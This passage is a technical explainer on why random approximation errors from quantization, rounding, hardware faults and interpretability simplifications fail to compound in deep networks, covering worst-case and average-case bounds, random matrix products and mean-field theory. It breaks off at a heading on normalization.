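# Why random approximation errors fail to compound in deep networks

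## What it means for errors to compound

A deep neural network computes its output through a series of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. If one layer's output is slightly wrong, every later layer works from a wrong input, and the final error could in principle be far larger than the initial one. Bounds on this growth are easy to derive and allow for enormous errors, but the errors measured in real networks are often far smaller. Engineers rely on this when they round a language model's numbers to four bits before releasing it.

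A layer outputs a list of numbers called its activations. To compute the next layer's activations, the network multiplies this list by a table of numbers, the weight matrix, and then applies a simple activation function to each result. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs are useful.

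In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the list it receives, rather than replacing the list: h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)), where h(l) is the list entering layer l and f(h(l)) is the update. This running sum is called the residual stream. An error that enters it stays there unless a later update happens to cancel it.

### Where the errors come from

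Rounding is the most familiar source of approximation error. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so the model needs less memory but every weight is slightly wrong. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, evaluated 76 quantized versions of ten models. At four bits, models with 7 billion parameters or more mostly kept over 90% of their above-chance performance, and at two bits performance broadly collapsed. At three bits, under the same rounding method, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept 88% and the 0.6-billion-parameter one kept 31%.

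Hardware can also corrupt the activations themselves. *Approximate multipliers* are circuits that save resources by computing products inexactly. In neuromorphic chips, each neuron is a physical component that can fail independently. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) assumes that at most about one in a thousand neurons fails.

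The remaining source of error is the simplification researchers make when they explain a working network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm that a person can follow. Their explanation usually covers the large, orderly part of the weights and leaves out a small remainder with no visible pattern, which *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) calls structureless noise. The simplified network therefore differs from the real one at every layer, much as a rounded network does.

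Only the errors from faulty hardware are random in the ordinary sense. Rounding a given weight gives the same result every time, and the remainder that an explanation leaves out is a fixed set of numbers. Treating the other two kinds of error as random means assuming that they have no systematic relation to the rest of the network, which can be wrong.

### One layer at a time

Let e(l) be the total error entering layer l, that is, the approximate activations minus the exact ones. Two things happen in the layer. It transforms the error it received, and its own approximation adds a new one. For small errors,

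e(l+1) ≈ J(l) e(l) + δ(l).

Here J(l) is the matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to tiny changes in its input, and δ(l) is the fresh error. For a ReLU network, the first term is exact as long as the error does not change the sign of any neuron's pre-activation.

Zhou and colleagues make the same split without assuming that errors are small. To isolate the inherited error, they run the rounded network's activations through the exact layer. To isolate the fresh error, they run the exact activations through the rounded layer. The remainder is an interaction term. In the Qwen3 models, the interaction term was comparatively small at most depths, and the inherited error dominated the total. The size of the final error therefore depends mostly on how J transforms existing errors.

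### The worst case

Measure an error by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖e‖. The operator norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix J can stretch any vector. The inherited error therefore grows by at most that factor, and the fresh error adds at most its own length:

‖e(l+1)‖ ≤ ‖J(l)‖ ‖e(l)‖ + ‖δ(l)‖.

Apply this at every layer in turn, starting from no error, and the total after L layers is at most

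‖δ(0)‖ ‖J(1)‖ ‖J(2)‖ ⋯ ‖J(L−1)‖ + ‖δ(1)‖ ‖J(2)‖ ⋯ ‖J(L−1)‖ + ⋯ + ‖δ(L−1)‖.

The bound on each new error is multiplied by the operator norm ‖J‖ of every later layer. A bound that holds for all inputs uses the largest value of each ‖J‖ over all inputs, called the layer's Lipschitz constant. If the activation function's slope never exceeds 1, the operator norm of the weight matrix is at least as large as this constant and can be used in its place. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that weight matrices rarely have an operator norm below 1, so the bound grows exponentially with depth. With a norm of 2 at every layer, fifty layers give a factor of about 10^15.

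The product bound is worse for transformers. A residual layer adds an update to its input, so if the update copies the input, the layer doubles everything, including errors. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that standard attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between positions in a text, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a product bound requires a limit on the inputs or a modified design. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) built such a design and capped the weight matrices during training. Their 145-million-parameter model matched an ordinary baseline's accuracy of about 39%, with a bound of 10^264. Yet its largest activation was 160 over a batch of 393,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). The size of activations is only indirect evidence about sensitivity to errors, but they reasonably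 take it as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. When they forced the bound down to 10, accuracy fell to 21%.

An earlier bound needs even less information about the network. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) treats a network as a distributed system whose neurons can stop or send arbitrary values, and extends the analysis to neurons that compute with reduced precision. It proves that each later layer multiplies an error by at most the product of the number of neurons, the largest weight and the steepest slope of the activation function, and that this bound is tight.

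The bound is tight in the sense that some network, on some input, with some pattern of errors, reaches it, so no smaller formula built from the same few numbers would hold for every network. In the proof, the error reaches the bound only when the weights that carry it all equal the maximum, the errors all push the same way, and every faulty neuron errs by as much as the assumptions permit. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the bound is tight for a network with no redundancy, meaning one with the fewest neurons that can do its job. The bound's tightness does not establish how close an ordinary trained network comes to it.

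Suppose 100 neurons feed 100 others, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the activation function has slope 1. The formula from *When Neurons Fail* gives a factor of 100 × 0.1 = 10. This is exact if all the weights are positive, because an error that is equal at every neuron then comes out ten times as long. If the signs are random, the operator norm is only about 2, but the formula still gives 10 because it does not depend on the signs.

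### The average case

Most errors do not point in the worst direction. When an error points in a random direction, a matrix multiplies its squared length, on average, by the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the matrix's squared entries) divided by the number of inputs. In the example, the 10,000 weights contribute 0.01 each to the squared norm, for a total of 100. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives 1, so a random error keeps the same length on average.

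This average factor is called the gain, written χ. The symbol comes from the theory of randomly initialized networks. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) gives the standard treatment of that theory, and *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) refines it.

Now let v(l) be the mean squared length of the total error entering layer l, and let each layer add a fresh error of mean squared length σ². Then

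v(l+1) = χ v(l) + σ².

Squaring J(l)e(l) + δ(l) also produces a cross term, which is positive when the new error points in the same direction as the inherited error and negative when it points in the opposite direction. The recurrence omits this term, which is valid if the two errors are unrelated on average. If the initial error is zero, the total after L layers is σ²(1 + χ + χ² + ⋯ + χ^(L−1)).

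| Gain χ | After 10 layers | After 50 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5σ² | 10σ² | 10σ² |
| 1 | 10σ² | 50σ² | 100σ² |
| 1.1 | 16σ² | 1,164σ² | 137,796σ² |

With χ = 0.9, the squared error levels off at σ²/(1 − χ) as depth increases. With χ = 1, it is the sum of independent contributions from each layer. Errors compound when the total grows faster with depth than this sum, as it does with χ = 1.1. The gain χ also determines which layers contribute most to the error. In a fifty-layer network, the first ten layers account for 62% of the final squared error at χ = 1.1, while the last ten account for about 65% at χ = 0.9.

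A 10% change in the gain makes little difference over ten layers, but over a hundred it separates harmless errors from ruinous ones. A measured gain can also mislead, as the all-plus matrix shows. It has the same Frobenius norm as the random-sign matrix, so its gain for a random error is also 1. But after one such layer, all the error's entries are equal, so the error is no longer random, and a second all-plus layer multiplies its squared length by 100. The recurrence with a constant χ holds only if each layer's matrix is unrelated to the errors that earlier layers pass to it. Measuring each layer's norm separately can't show whether this condition holds.

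Fresh errors can also be correlated. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) writes the error in a residual stream as the sum of the errors in all the updates so far. If those errors are independent, their variances add, as in the χ = 1 row of the table. If every layer's error contains the same bias b, the biases add up to 50b after fifty layers. Squared, that is 2,500b², compared with 50b² for independent errors of the same size. This is compounding by the definition above, with a gain of exactly 1.

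*Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds the same split inside a single matrix multiplication. When each output sums m imprecise products, the random part of the squared error grows with m, and the part due to a nonzero average error grows with m². The paper then adds up the layers' errors without multiplying the early ones by later weights, which in effect assumes a gain of 1.

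### Absolute and relative error

The discussion so far concerns absolute error. An error of length 1 is serious in a residual stream of length 2 but may be trivial in one of length 200. Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before computing each update, so the error in the next computation's input is closer to the relative error, which is the error's length divided by the stream's length.

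Absolute and relative error can move in opposite directions. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) injected small perturbations at the input of six language models and tracked them through the layers. In GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, the first layer multiplies the squared length of the stream by 123 and the squared length of the error by about 31. The absolute error therefore grows, but the squared relative error falls to about a quarter of its initial value. The relative error kept falling at every later step. Basu and colleagues attribute this mostly to the stream growing faster than the error, and little to damping of the error itself. The pattern is less consistent in newer models. In Qwen3-8B, the relative error shrank at 18 of 35 steps and grew at the rest.

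The recurrence also holds when error is measured relative to the size of the stream, but the gain then includes the stream's growth. Zhou and colleagues measured this relative gain and the fresh error at each layer of five Qwen3 models rounded to three bits, then iterated the recurrence from the first layer without the cross terms. The result closely matched the error they observed. This match is decent evidence that the simple equation describes real networks, though its inputs came from the same runs it reproduced. In the middle layers, the relative gain stayed above 1 in the smaller models and mostly near or slightly below 1 in the larger ones. The recurrence does not explain why the gains take these values.

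Relative error can also mislead, because a few very large activations can dominate the total. When Zhou and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the overall ratio of signal to error correctly predicted which model kept more of its performance 48% of the time, no better than chance. The ratio for a typical coordinate of the stream was right about 88% of the time.

Gross and colleagues encountered the gap between worst-case and actual error while proving bounds for a small trained transformer. They speculated that in many cases there is no short, human-interpretable description of why such errors fail to compound. The question is whether they are right, or whether there is a short explanation of why errors don't grow in a particular network, one that someone can check without redoing the whole computation.

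## How independent errors cancel

The simplest reason errors stay small is that unrelated errors partly cancel. This needs no training or special design. The cancellation happens when a layer adds up many small errors, and again when the matrices of later layers act on the total.

### Adding up small errors

Suppose n errors all have size a, and each is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the rest. If all the signs agree, the total has size na. We can find the typical size by squaring the sum, which gives n terms equal to a², plus a cross term for every pair of different errors. Each cross term is as likely to be negative as positive, so the cross terms average to zero. The mean squared total is therefore na², and the typical total has size √n·a. For 10,000 errors, that is 100a, compared with 10,000a when all the signs agree.

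The average holds as long as no two errors are correlated. If the errors are fully independent, large totals are also rare. By Hoeffding's inequality, the total exceeds λ√n·a with probability at most 2exp(−λ²/2), which is less than one in a thousand at λ = 4.

To account for independent errors cancelling, numerical analysts have long used a rule of thumb that replaces the constant in a worst-case rounding bound with its square root. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, gave the first rigorous justification of this rule for a wide class of algorithms.

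### Rounding errors in one sum

A computer rounds the result of every addition and multiplication, which in effect multiplies the result by 1 + δ for some small δ. The largest possible size of δ is the unit roundoff u, about 6 × 10^−8 in 32-bit arithmetic (single precision) and 5 × 10^−4 in 16-bit arithmetic (half precision). To compute one neuron's pre-activation, the computer multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds the products. Each product goes through at most n roundings on its way into the final sum, so it picks up a factor of up to

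(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)⋯(1 + δₙ).

In the worst case this factor differs from 1 by nu/(1 − nu). Higham and Mary take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and then apply Hoeffding's inequality. If the rounding errors are independent and average to zero, the factor differs from 1 by at most

exp(λ√n·u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1 ≈ λ√n·u

with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). The whole sum's error is then at most this amount times the sum of the products' absolute values. The chance of failure is up to n times larger for the whole sum, because the bound has to hold for all n products at once, but a slightly larger λ makes up for that.

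For n = 1,000 in half precision, the worst-case bound allows an error of 95%, which is too loose to be useful. With λ = 6, the probabilistic bound is just under 10% and fails with a probability of about one in 30,000. In Higham and Mary's tests at this length, the actual error was around 1%.

They also ran 5,000 tests in single precision on random vectors with entries between 0 and 1. The error grew like √n, and the bound with λ = 1 failed only once, even though the theorem guarantees nothing for a λ that small. Matrices from real applications gave similar results. In 1,139 LU factorizations, a standard step in solving linear equations, the bound with λ = 1 failed twice, and λ = 2.26 was enough for every matrix. The actual errors were often a few orders of magnitude smaller than the bound.

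### When rounding errors behave as if they were random

The theorem assumes independent errors, but ordinary rounding is deterministic. Higham and Mary found that the assumption fails when a computer repeatedly adds the same number. Each step produces the same rounding error until the running total passes a power of two, so the errors reinforce each other and their total grows faster than √n. The bound also fails when the errors have a nonzero average, as in very long sums of positive numbers.

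Connolly, Higham and Mary, in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, replace independence with the weaker condition that each error averages to zero whatever the earlier errors were. Stochastic rounding meets this condition by design. It rounds a number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. The bound remains a rule of thumb for ordinary rounding, as *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) points out.

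The assumption that errors average to zero seems to be a good one for the operations inside neural networks. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) built a tool that uses error bounds based on this assumption to test GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a network's operations on a graphics chip. The tool raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. Very loose bounds would also avoid false alarms, but these were tight enough to catch 116 of 124 deliberately introduced faults on one of the GPUs. Shi considers the assumption plausible when the inputs scramble the last digits of the numbers, and expects it to fail on structured inputs such as lists of identical values.

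Errors can also cancel more than the theorem guarantees. When Higham and Mary used vectors with entries between −1 and 1, the error hardly grew with n. Each rounding error is proportional to the running total at that step. If all the terms are positive, the running total grows in proportion to n, but if the signs are mixed, the terms partly cancel and it grows only like √n. The individual rounding errors are then smaller, and their sum, relative to the sum of the terms' absolute values, no longer depends on n. Their later paper, *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, proves a much smaller bound for data with a mean at or near zero.

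### Rounding errors in a whole network

Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) extended this analysis to networks in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*. They prove that a network with rounding errors outputs exactly what it would have computed without rounding if its weights were slightly different. In a layer with n inputs, the relative change needed in any weight is at most about n·u in the worst case, plus a term for the activation function. If the rounding errors in the matrix multiplication average to zero in the sense of Connolly and colleagues, the n·u term becomes λ√n·u. If the weights and inputs are also independent random numbers and the weights average to zero, the term becomes c·u, where c is about 2.5 for normally distributed weights, whatever the size of the layer.

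In tests on two small networks trained to recognize items of clothing, the √n bound was much closer to the measured values than the worst-case bound but still pessimistic. The bound without n was much sharper. Trained weights are not independent random numbers, so the good fit of the bound without n is an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

The result also doesn't settle whether errors compound. Rounding errors are equivalent to small changes in each layer's weights, but those changes could still have a large effect on the output. Bounding the output error requires multiplying the size of these changes by the network's condition number, which measures how strongly small relative changes in the weights and input affect the output. Of the two networks, the one with convolutional layers had equivalent weight changes about ten times smaller, but its condition number was about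 ten times larger, so the two had output errors of similar size.

Measurements on larger models suggest that rounding errors don't build up with depth either. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) ran the same models in single precision on four types of GPU and compared the results of every operator (an elementary step such as a matrix multiplication). In the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than theoretical bounds on the rounding error of each operator alone. They attribute such gaps to cancellation between positive and negative terms. In the image classifier ResNet-152, the differences and the bounds were both around 10^−5.

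In all three models, the average difference stayed roughly flat from the first operator to the last, apart from isolated spikes. A comparison between two chips misses any error that both make, so it may understate the total error. But if the networks strongly amplified small errors, the differences between chips should have grown too. Cancellation within a single sum can't explain why the differences stayed flat, because every error also passes through the matrices of all the later layers.

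### What a matrix does to a random error

The argument about cross terms also explains the formula given earlier for a matrix's average effect on a random error. Let M be a matrix with d inputs, and let the error x have independent entries with mean zero and variance s². Entry i of the output is the sum of M_ij x_j over all j. When we square it, the cross terms again average to zero, which leaves s² times the sum of the squared entries in row i. Adding up all the rows gives a mean squared output length of s²‖M‖_F², where ‖M‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The mean squared input length is ds². The typical stretch is therefore

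‖M‖_F / √d.

Every d × d matrix has d perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches them. The operator norm is the largest singular value, while ‖M‖_F/√d is the root mean square of all d. They are equal only if all the singular values are equal, as in a rotation. The all-plus matrix from the earlier example is the opposite extreme, with only one nonzero singular value.

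How much an individual error's stretch differs from the average also depends on the singular values. For a normally distributed error, the standard deviation of the squared stretch, relative to its mean, is at most √2·‖M‖/‖M‖_F. This bound is about 9% for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent Gaussian entries, so nearly every random error stretches by close to the typical factor. For the all-plus matrix it is 141%, and the average is a poor predictor of how much any one error stretches.

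### The Frobenius norm of a product

Two layers in a row multiply an error by a product of matrices, AB. Let d be the inner dimension, the number of activations that pass from B to A. Each column of B is a vector with d entries. If these columns point in random directions relative to A, then A stretches each of them by about ‖A‖_F/√d. Adding up their squared lengths gives

‖AB‖_F ≈ ‖A‖_F ‖B‖_F / √d.

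In a longer chain of independent matrices, the Frobenius norm of the product is about the product of the Frobenius norms, divided by √d for each inner dimension d.

Some matrices in the chain can be fixed rather than random. *Row-aware Randomized SVD with applications* (2024) states that if G is an m × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1, and S and T are fixed matrices, then the root mean square of ‖SGT‖_F is exactly ‖S‖_F‖T‖_F. Since ‖G‖_F is about √(mn), this agrees with the rule for a chain whose inner dimensions are m and n.

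*Finding structure with randomness* (2009) also bounds the worst case, showing that the average operator norm of SGT is at most ‖S‖‖T‖_F + ‖S‖_F‖T‖. Suppose that S and T each stretch one direction by 10 and send all perpendicular directions to zero, and that G is 1,000 × 1,000, divided by √1,000 so that its operator norm is about 2. Multiplying the three operator norms gives 200, but the average operator norm of the product is at most 6.3. This is because every output of T lies along a single line, which G turns in a random direction, and S keeps only the part of the resulting vector that lies along the direction it stretches. In d dimensions, that part is typically about 1/√d of the vector's length.

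### Ten random matrices in a row

The same misalignment occurs in a chain of ordinary random layers, such as ten large d × d matrices with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d and no activation functions. Each matrix has a Frobenius norm of about √d. By the product rule, the whole product also has a Frobenius norm of about √d, so the typical stretch is about 1. Each matrix has an operator norm of about 2, so multiplying the norms gives a worst-case bound of about 2^10 = 1,024.

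The true operator norm of the product lies between these figures, and random matrix theory gives its value. Penson and Życzkowski (2011), in *Product of Ginibre matrices*, derive the distribution of the squared singular values for a product of L such matrices as d becomes large. The distribution runs from 0 to

(L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L.

For one matrix the upper end is 4, which confirms the norm of 2. For ten matrices it is 11^11/10^10 ≈ 28.5, so the operator norm is about √28.5 ≈ 5.3. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, give the same formula for deep networks without activation functions, and their simulations of networks 1,000 neurons wide closely match the predicted distribution. The upper end alone doesn't rule out a few larger outliers, but a theorem by Haagerup and Thorbjørnsen, cited in *On the Asymptotic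 Spectrum of Products of Independent Random Matrices* (2010), does so for large Gaussian matrices.

| Matrices | Product of operator norms | True operator norm of the product | Typical stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 11.7 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 16.5 | 1 |

For large L, the true norm is close to √(eL), where e ≈ 2.718, so even the worst possible input error grows only like the square root of the depth. The first matrix may double an error, but the resulting direction is unrelated to the directions that the second matrix stretches most. Over ten layers, the worst-case error grows by an average factor of 1.18 per layer, and *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015) shows that this average approaches 1 as the number of matrices grows. More generally, *The norm of products of free random variables*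 finds that in long products of idealized, infinitely large independent matrices, the growth rate of the norm depends on the root mean square of the singular values, not on the largest one.

Full independence is sufficient for this result but not necessary. Penson and Życzkowski cite a proof that the tenth power of one Gaussian matrix has the same distribution of singular values as a product of ten different ones. The result does not hold if the matrix is symmetric, meaning that entry (i, j) equals entry (j, i). With the same entry variance, a symmetric matrix still has an operator norm of 2 and a typical stretch of 1, but the vectors it stretches most stay on the same line, so the next copy stretches them again. After ten copies, the operator norm is 2^10, or 1,024, and a random error is typically about 130 times as long as it was at the start.

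Training adjusts all of a network's matrices together, which could align their most sensitive directions in a similar way. The product rule is therefore only a guess for a trained network until someone checks it against the actual weights.

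## How perturbations spread through randomly initialized networks

An untrained network is the closest real case to the random matrices of the previous section, because its weights are independent random numbers. But it also has an activation function between each pair of consecutive matrices, which changes the size of both the activations and the errors. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) calculated this effect in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* using mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces averages over many interacting parts with their expected values.

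### The size of the activations

Take a network with N neurons in every layer. Each weight is a normally distributed random number with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and each neuron adds a random constant, its bias, with variance σ_b². A pre-activation is then a sum of many unrelated terms, so in a wide layer the pre-activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Its variance q measures the size of the signal. If φ is the activation function and z is a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1), the variance in the next layer is

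q′ = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²,

where E is the average over z. The equation is exact only for infinitely wide layers.

Poole and colleagues compared it with simulations of networks 1,000 neurons wide that used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. As predicted, q settled at a fixed value q* whatever the size of the input, often within four layers. Without biases, q* is zero if σ_w is below 1, so every input shrinks toward zero. If σ_w is above 1, the network enlarges small inputs and shrinks large ones until they reach the same size.

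### The correlation between two inputs

To follow an error, treat the exact and the approximate activations as two inputs to the same network. Once both have size q*, their squared distance per neuron is 2q*(1 − c), where c is the correlation between them. In the next layer the correlation is

C(c) = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*,

where u₁ and u₂ are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c. Identical inputs stay identical, so C(1) = 1. Near this point the slope of the map determines what happens to a small error: 1 − C(c) ≈ χ(1 − c), with

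χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

Here φ′ is the slope of the activation function, and χ is the gain from the first section. The activation function multiplies the error at each neuron by its local slope, and the random weights then multiply the mean squared error by σ_w². In the previous section's chain of Gaussian matrices, both factors were 1.

### Order and chaos

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. The representations of any two inputs become more alike from layer to layer, until the output is practically the same for both. Errors therefore fade with depth, along with the information about which input the network received.

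If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. Errors grow exponentially while they are small, and the correlation between the exact and approximate activations eventually settles at a value c* below 1. That value doesn't depend on the size of the initial error, so in a deep enough network an error in the last digit does as much damage as an error in the first. Raising σ_w with the biases held fixed pushes c* towards zero, where the approximate activations are uncorrelated with the exact ones. In the simulations by Poole and colleagues, the correlation took about 20 layers to settle.

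They were interested in chaos because it lets a random network compute complicated functions. When they passed a circle of inputs through a chaotic network, it came out as a tangled curve, and the theory predicts that such curves become exponentially more bent with depth. A high gain makes these functions both complicated and sensitive to errors.

*Deep Information Propagation* used the theory to predict how deep a network can be and still be trainable. In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs (measured by 1 − c) eventually shrinks by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 every −1/ln χ layers. This depth scale is about 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9 and about 100 layers at χ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at χ = 1. The paper tested the prediction by training networks of 10 to 300 layers on two small image datasets with two training algorithms. The networks learned if they were at most about six depth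 scales deep, which is 57 layers at χ = 0.9. This limit looked the same for both datasets and both algorithms.

Networks also fail to train if χ is too large. Training computes gradients, which determine how to adjust each weight, by working backwards from the output, and each layer multiplies the squared gradient by the same χ. In random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, the gradients vanished exponentially in the ordered phase and exploded in the chaotic phase, over many orders of magnitude. A very deep network of this kind therefore has to start close to χ = 1 to train. Errors rarely explode in practice partly because engineers discard the settings that would make them explode, since networks with those settings don't learn.

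The same paper also examined dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons and so adds a fresh error at every layer. Two copies of the same input gradually drift apart when different neurons are switched off in each. Even a very small amount of dropout makes perfect correlation unstable and the depth scale finite for every choice of weights. Switching off 1% of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

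### The gain of a ReLU network

The slope of ReLU is 0 for half of the neurons and 1 for the other half, so E[φ′²] = 1/2 and χ = σ_w²/2. The average squared output is q/2, so without biases q′ = σ_w²q/2. He initialization, the usual choice for ReLU networks, sets σ_w² = 2. This gives q′ = q and χ = 1, so both the signal and a small error keep their size. With any other σ_w², both would grow or shrink by the same factor in each layer, so the relative error would not change.

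A gain of 1 applies only to small errors, however. For larger differences, the ReLU network's correlation map is

C(c) = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π.

The map from the correlation c between two inputs at one layer to their correlation at the next has slope 1 at c = 1 and a lower slope everywhere else, so different inputs move closer together. Two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.87 after ten and about 0.996 after a hundred. By then their squared distance has fallen by a factor of about 280, while a tiny error has hardly changed. The squared error has therefore grown about 280-fold relative to the squared distance between inputs, which the network uses to tell them apart.

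Labatie's *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measures error as the ratio of noise to the variation of the activations across inputs. He proves that this ratio rises with depth in a wide ReLU network with He initialization. In his tests with 200 layers of 512 neurons, the growth per layer slowed towards zero, but by then nearly all the variation between inputs lay along a single direction. A gain of 1 prevents the error from growing exponentially but still allows the useful signal to fade.

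### Why many activation functions have a gain above 1

For most other activation functions, errors grow or shrink even when the signal stays the same size. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) studies when a random network's outputs on different inputs become nearly independent, and its method also gives the gain.

They write the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, the first four of which are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z:

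φ(z) = a₀ + a₁z + a₂(z² − 1) + a₃(z³ − 3z) + ⋯

These polynomials are useful because their products have simple averages on correlated inputs. If u₁ and u₂ are standard normal variables with correlation c, the degree-n polynomial at u₁ times the degree-m polynomial at u₂ averages to n!·cⁿ when n = m and to zero otherwise.

Suppose that there are no biases, that q = 1, and that the weights keep it there, which requires σ_w² = 1/E[φ(z)²]. The correlation map then becomes

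C(c) = p₀ + p₁c + p₂c² + p₃c³ + ⋯, where pₙ = n!·aₙ² / E[φ(z)²].

Each pₙ is the share of the mean squared activation that comes from degree n. No share is negative, and together they add up to 1. The gain is the slope at c = 1:

χ = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + ⋯

So the gain is the average degree of the activation function, weighted by these shares. The share of degree 0 comes from a₀, which is the mean of φ(z). If this mean is zero, every remaining degree is at least 1, so the average is too. The average equals 1 only if the entire function has degree 1, which makes it linear. Every nonlinear activation function with zero mean therefore has a gain above 1.

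ReLU avoids this because its mean isn't zero. Its constant part has a share of 1/π ≈ 0.32, its linear part 0.5, and its higher-degree parts the remaining 0.18. The constant part exactly offsets the higher-degree parts, so the average degree is 1. Subtracting the mean from ReLU removes the constant part and scales up the other shares, so the gain rises to π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.47.

| Activation function | σ_w² that keeps q = 1 | Gain χ | Growth of a small squared error over 50 layers |
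|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 2.54 | 1.18 | 3,600 |
| ReLU minus its mean | 2.93 | 1.47 | 2 × 10^8 |

The last column assumes that the error stays small. At these rates, an error that starts at a thousandth of the activations' length would become as large as the activations after roughly 40 layers with the shifted ReLU and 90 with tanh.

Biases can lower the gain. A bias adds the same constant to the exact and approximate activations, which has the same effect as increasing the share of degree 0. A tanh network with σ_w² = 2.15 and σ_b² = 0.15 also keeps q at 1, but its gain is 1.

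Random weights alone do not prevent errors from compounding, because the typical growth factor can be greater than 1. Subtracting a constant from the activation function can change a network's final squared error by a factor of 100 million, even if the weights are equally random and the activations equally stable.

### What changes in networks of finite width

In a real layer, the average over N neurons differs a little from its expected value, so the gain fluctuates from layer to layer. These fluctuations matter because gains multiply. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared error by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average over many networks stays constant, but a typical network gets about as many factors of 1.1 as of 0.9, and its error shrinks because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The average stays constant only because the error grows a lot in a few networks.

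*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* calculates this effect. The logarithm of a small squared error performs a random walk, and its average change per layer is

ln χ + a/N,

where a is a negative number that depends on the activation function and the weights. For ReLU it is −5/2. With He initialization, the typical squared error after 100 layers is therefore 78% of its initial value at width 1,000, and only 2% at width 64. This doesn't help the relative error, since the typical size of the activations falls at the same rate.

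For tanh networks with χ = 1, the paper finds that the squared error typically shrinks about 14-fold over 100 layers at width 64. Keeping the typical error constant requires raising σ_w² by about 8/N when σ_b² is 0.05. Simulations closely matched the formula for widths of 256 and above. The correction is too small to stop errors from growing in a network clearly in the chaotic phase. With the shifted ReLU, for example, ln χ is 0.38, and the correction at width 64 is −0.04.

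Finite width also makes individual networks differ. In the tanh example, the paper's figures imply that the logarithm of the squared error after 100 layers has a standard deviation of about 2.5. One network's squared error can therefore easily be ten times larger or smaller than another's, even though both networks' weights come from the same distribution. Labatie found a similar spread in 10,000 simulations of ReLU networks with 128 channels per layer (a channel is a group of neurons that share their weights), and the spread widened steadily over 200 layers. The gain computed from σ_w and φ describes a whole family of networks, so it can be a poor estimate for an individual network that is deep and narrow.

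### Residual connections

The networks so far have no residual stream. A residual layer outputs h + f(h), so the skip path carries h, including any existing error, forward unchanged, and f adds a further error caused by the error in its input. If the weights in f are random and independent of h, the cross term between these two errors averages to zero. The squared error therefore grows on average by a factor of 1 + χ_f per layer, where χ_f is the factor by which f alone multiplies the squared error.

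Residual connections make absolute errors worse. With χ_f = 1, the squared error doubles at every layer, whereas in a plain network it stays constant. The signal also grows. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) shows that without normalization the variance of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth. If the squared error and the signal variance both double at every layer, the relative error stays constant, but the numbers soon become too large to compute with.

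One remedy is to make the updates small. If a network with L layers multiplies each update by 1/√L, the squared error grows by a factor of 1 + χ_f/L per layer. For χ_f = 1, the total growth is (1 + 1/L)^L, which stays below e ≈ 2.72 however many layers there are. The total is bounded because each layer changes the stream less in a deeper network.

### Normalization

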